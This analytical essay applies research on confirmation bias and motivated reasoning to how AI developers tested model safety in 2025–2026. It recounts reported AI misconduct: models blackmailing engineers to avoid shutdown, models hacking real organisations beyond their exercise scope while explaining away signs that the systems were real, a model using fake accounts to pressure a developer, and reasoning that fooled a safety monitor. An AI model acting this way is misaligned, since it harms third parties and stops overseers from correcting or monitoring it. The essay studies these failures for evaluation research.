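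The expert mistakes that Yudkowsky lists at the end of the chapter look more like the cold task. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the physicists expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had not considered a reaction in lithium-7. In his words, they "correctly solved the wrong equation". Even-handed checking of the terms they had written down would not have revealed the one they had left out. Wason's participants had the same trouble when "increasing" never occurred to them. The experiment is therefore relevant to experts and catastrophe as an example of failing to think of possibilities, but Yudkowsky uses it to introduce a point about motives.

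### How Taber and Lodge's findings have held up

Later studies have supported some of the six findings much more than others. Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009), in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, extended the work to eight issues and again found strong support for disconfirmation bias. But Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for polarization in three large survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found none.

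Most people may not care enough about those subjects to show the original result, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people to name an issue they cared deeply about and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about it. In the first of five experiments, which analysed 1,782 people, each person responded to four arguments. People showed disconfirmation bias, disparaging about 9% of the arguments when all four supported their position and 25% when all four opposed it, and spending longer on the opposing ones. But their attitudes did not become stronger, whether they had read opposing arguments or a mixture.

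This null result is weaker than it looks, because people started with an average certainty of 97 out of 100 and could hardly go higher. In the third experiment, people read either an unrelated text or a passionate but civil paragraph against their position, and those who read the rebuttal ended up half a point lower on a seven-point scale of agreement with their own position. For the fourth, Velez and Liu devised scales with more room at the top, which asked, for example, what people would sacrifice for their cause. They also made the paragraphs insulting, and this time people became more extreme. The fifth experiment used the new scales with both kinds of paragraph, and only the insulting kind made people more extreme.

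The prior attitude effect also held up in Velez and Liu's second experiment, and was larger for the issues people cared about most. These two findings are enough to support Yudkowsky's warning about authors, because an author who judges unwelcome results more harshly will publish a slanted selection even if every reader responds sensibly. But he also said that gathering more evidence may not bring biased people to agreement. That looks too pessimistic for civil argument, since people tend to move towards unwelcome evidence even while resisting it.

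The sophistication effect remains uncertain. The Cultural Cognition Project reports in *Motivated system 2 reasoning* that people with more scientific knowledge and better number skills are more polarized over risks. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, however, the most politically knowledgeable third of participants shifted more toward the opposing argument than the least knowledgeable third did, though this analysis was exploratory and the result only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Neither study tested Yudkowsky's more alarming idea that teaching people about biases makes them worse at changing their minds.

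### People who believe the risk is high

Nearly all of the chapter's examples concern false reassurance. Yudkowsky assumes that extinction is an unwelcome prospect, so motivated reasoning will favour the belief that we are safe. That is probably right for most people. But disconfirmation bias leads people to protect whatever they already believe or want to believe, and someone who has spent years warning of a disaster may have a reputation, a job and friends that depend on the warning. Evidence of safety is then unwelcome. If these authors check reassuring drafts twice and alarming drafts once, the invented figures above reverse, leaving 20 false alarms and 10 false reassurances.

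Research on politics gives no reason to exempt either camp. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that conservatives and liberals were similarly motivated to reject scientific findings that conflicted with their attitudes.

Yudkowsky tells readers to inspect comforting and discomforting ideas equally, and he applies this rule to his own forecasts. He had once put a 90% chance on the development of artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by the time of the chapter he thought the statement "complete gibberish". He does not discuss why someone might want to believe in a catastrophe. When he imagines critics calling a story about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive, he answers that this is literary criticism and has no bearing on whether asteroids hit the Earth. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to his own suggestion that people who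 dismiss extinction are avoiding an unpleasant thought.

Yudkowsky more or less concedes this in a section titled "A final caution". He says that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first refute the opponent's factual errors, and that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. He wants analyses to end in "testable real-world assertions". For asteroids, that means studying astronomy and the historical record. His other example is whether a machine's intelligence would increase slowly or extremely fast. He criticises the journalist Joel Garreau for seeming to treat the slow version as more mature, because the question is technical and "no amount of psychologizing" can settle it.

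The rule is harder to follow in the second case. Past asteroid strikes left craters to count, but in 2008 nobody had a record of machines improving their own intelligence, so people could test only the assumptions behind a forecast. Checking those assumptions takes knowledge of the subject as well as of biases. Yudkowsky wanted the person who watches for biases on a physics-disaster committee to be a physicist too, because he doubted that someone who could not read the equations could check the work.

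## How assumptions about AI risk are tested in 2025 and 2026

AI developers now have working systems to study. They test their models before release and publish long accounts of the results. Klayman and Ha's analysis can be applied to these tests, although they did not write about AI safety. Its recommendations depend on the claim a developer wants to support.

### Two kinds of safety claim

The claim that a model behaves well everywhere covers every situation, so every test of it is a positive test, and one bad result refutes it. The weak point is how testers choose the situations. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 100, then 300 situations drawn at random have a 95% chance of exposing the misbehavior, but 300 variations on a single situation may never expose it.

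A developer may instead claim that harm arises only under certain listed conditions, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Here H is the list and T is all the conditions under which harm arises. If the list is too short, H lies inside T, as in the 2-4-6 task. Tests within the list then cannot reveal the missing conditions, but they can be found through tests outside the list or target tests on known incidents.

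The same test can be positive for one claim and negative for another. For example, watching a model do routine bookkeeping, which nobody has listed as dangerous, is a positive test of "the model behaves well everywhere" and a negative test of "harm arises only under the listed conditions". Advice to run more negative tests is therefore of little use to safety researchers until they have stated exactly what they are claiming.

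### Training on copies of the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to teach its models safe behaviour almost entirely through conversations. That worked while people mainly chatted with them. But Claude 4 models could also act as agents, using tools and taking actions themselves, and their good behaviour in conversation did not carry over to this use. In fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

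In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to fix this. The test covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They first trained on scenarios built like the test, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that material lowered it to about 1%.

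The researchers also ran automated audits on a wider range of misbehaviour, and training on copies of the test did not reduce misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) in those audits. Anyone who saw only the test scores would wrongly think that the problem was almost solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

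A very different set of training examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked better. With about one twenty-eighth as much material, the researchers matched their best score on the original test, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The blackmail test could not show that this model had learned something more general than the other.

Training on the copied scenarios removed failures from the kind of situation the testers were checking. Later tests of those situations were still what Klayman and Ha call positive tests of the broad claim, but they were much less likely to refute it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment". They caught the problem because they had kept some of their tests separate from the training. They add that the audits cover a limited set of failures and cannot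 rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

An accident exposed the next gap. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with exercises in which the model has to find hidden data on a target machine. In some exercises built by an outside partner, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude models then broke into real organisations' systems.

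Anthropic had relied on the exercises being sealed. It had also never tested what its models would do if an exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding events,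 were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The pattern resembles disconfirmation bias, since the model explained away evidence that would have required it to stop.

Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists among recent criticisms of the company a letter to Congress, later walked back, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That explanation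 is reasonable, and nothing here proves that anyone checked the first account less carefully because it was comforting. But Anthropic did give Congress a conclusion that its later experiments undermined.

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes it seem even less likely that the misconfiguration is a full explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes exercises in which AISI deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

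Anthropic's staff also made an untested assumption when they searched for incidents. They first searched the runs in which they believed a model could have reached the internet, and assumed that they had identified all such runs. In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, they found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. A more careful search of the original runs would not have uncovered it. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity.

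What testers find also depends heavily on where they look. The three incidents in the July review came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester picking runs at random would need about 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run. Once Anthropic's researchers understood the circumstances, they built a simulated exercise around them, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first covers several models and the second comes from an automated tester that tries to provoke misbehaviour, but most of the difference probably comes from knowing what to test.

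Anthropic then checked whether one of its monitors, itself a language model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it was given Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50% without it. The repeated statements that nothing was real had persuaded the monitor as well. The extra information made this monitor much worse, which a developer who expected it to help could discover only through a comparison like this one.

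One of Anthropic's training decisions comes closer to the uneven checking that Yudkowsky warned about. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Weak evidence suggested that this practice made the model lazier. The version without it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now calls a mistake. Both findings were uncertain, and Anthropic gave more weight to the one that favoured the more usable product. That could be an honest judgement about noisy results, but the alignment tests were too imprecise to support much confidence that the two versions were equally safe.

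### A low estimate of risk

The incidents came to light while Anthropic was preparing a much broader assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report breaks the danger from misaligned models into a series of claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without the company knowing. Another is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the list of routes to catastrophe is long enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its estimate of this danger from "very low" to "low". It also mentions an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter that the company had not noticed earlier.

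METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

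To judge whether a model that passed an audit was under-tested, readers need to know how often the audit catches models that are known to be misaligned. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that a sound model passes the audit 95% of the time and a misaligned one 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls only to 8.6%. If misaligned models passed just half the time, it would fall to 5.5%. The developer would report the same clean result in both cases.

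METR's reason for accepting the low estimate, the models' limited ability, is also likely to stop applying. It is good evidence about the models Anthropic had in July, but much weaker evidence about their successors. Anthropic lists among its own limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

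Outsiders can check only part of this. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, therefore wants outside investigators to propose specific hypotheses about risk and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it themselves. An auditor who only checks a company's list is unlikely to discover what the list leaves out.

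### Do models scheme?

Some researchers suspect that models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals, which would be worse than recklessness. This assumption also needs testing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It criticises both for reading human traits into other minds, relying on anecdotes and often lacking proper control conditions.

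The blackmail scenario shows why controls matter. A transcript in which a model reasons its way to blackmail fits at least two explanations. The model may want to survive, or it may be continuing what looks like a story about a rogue AI. Collecting more such transcripts would not help, because both explanations predict them. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed the AI's name in a version of the test about sabotaging research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the name was not Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Both results favour the second explanation. They are not entirely reassuring, because a model that blackmails someone while acting out a story still does harm.

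Anthropic's reruns of the hacking incidents also work as controls. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for part of its exercise, and it became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond the assigned task, which is evidence against scheming in those cases. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is weak evidence the other way.

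XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the AISI exercises, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer. Deceiving someone to finish an assigned task is alarming, but it does not show that the model had a hidden goal. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were in a test.

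Repeating the exercise cannot settle that disagreement, since a model would behave well under either explanation. Testers need a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as one that the model has no reason to think is a test, but this is hard to build. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Researchers who believe that models scheme also face a temptation to count bad behaviour as scheming and good behaviour as successful concealment, which would let their theory explain every result, as phlogiston theory did.

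*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who previously studied cognitive biases for a US intelligence programme, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as with predictions about AI. The essay puts typical effects at roughly 10% each for choosing evidence, judging it and remembering it, and suggests that these multiply, which would give a combined effect of about 33%. That assumes all three push in the same direction, and the laboratory tasks behind the figures were much simpler than a judgement about AI. The essay also acknowledges that the bias can favour either side.

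### Incidents as target tests

Incidents provide the independently known cases that target tests need. Anthropic's earlier assumptions would have only partly predicted the hacking incidents. The company had already reported milder versions of both faults, self-serving reasoning and recklessness. In one business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But the company had not foreseen how severe the consequences could be or which circumstances would produce them.

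Anthropic has since turned the incidents into standard tests for new models. It also recreated a simplified version of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI system. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it in a way that encouraged cheating on tasks. This result shows that the test can catch a model likely to fail. If developers train their models on similar scenarios, however, they will face the same problem as with blackmail, and good scores will be weaker evidence of how the models behave in other situations.

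The four incidents, which Anthropic calls "valuable warning shots", are much smaller than the events that worry people most. Each involved a single copy of a model that was working on a narrow exercise and did not try to hide what it did. No AI has caused human extinction, so target tests can use only these smaller incidents. Researchers have to assume that a catastrophe would resemble them in the ways that matter, which the incidents themselves cannot confirm. The record also leaves out any incident that a model concealed.
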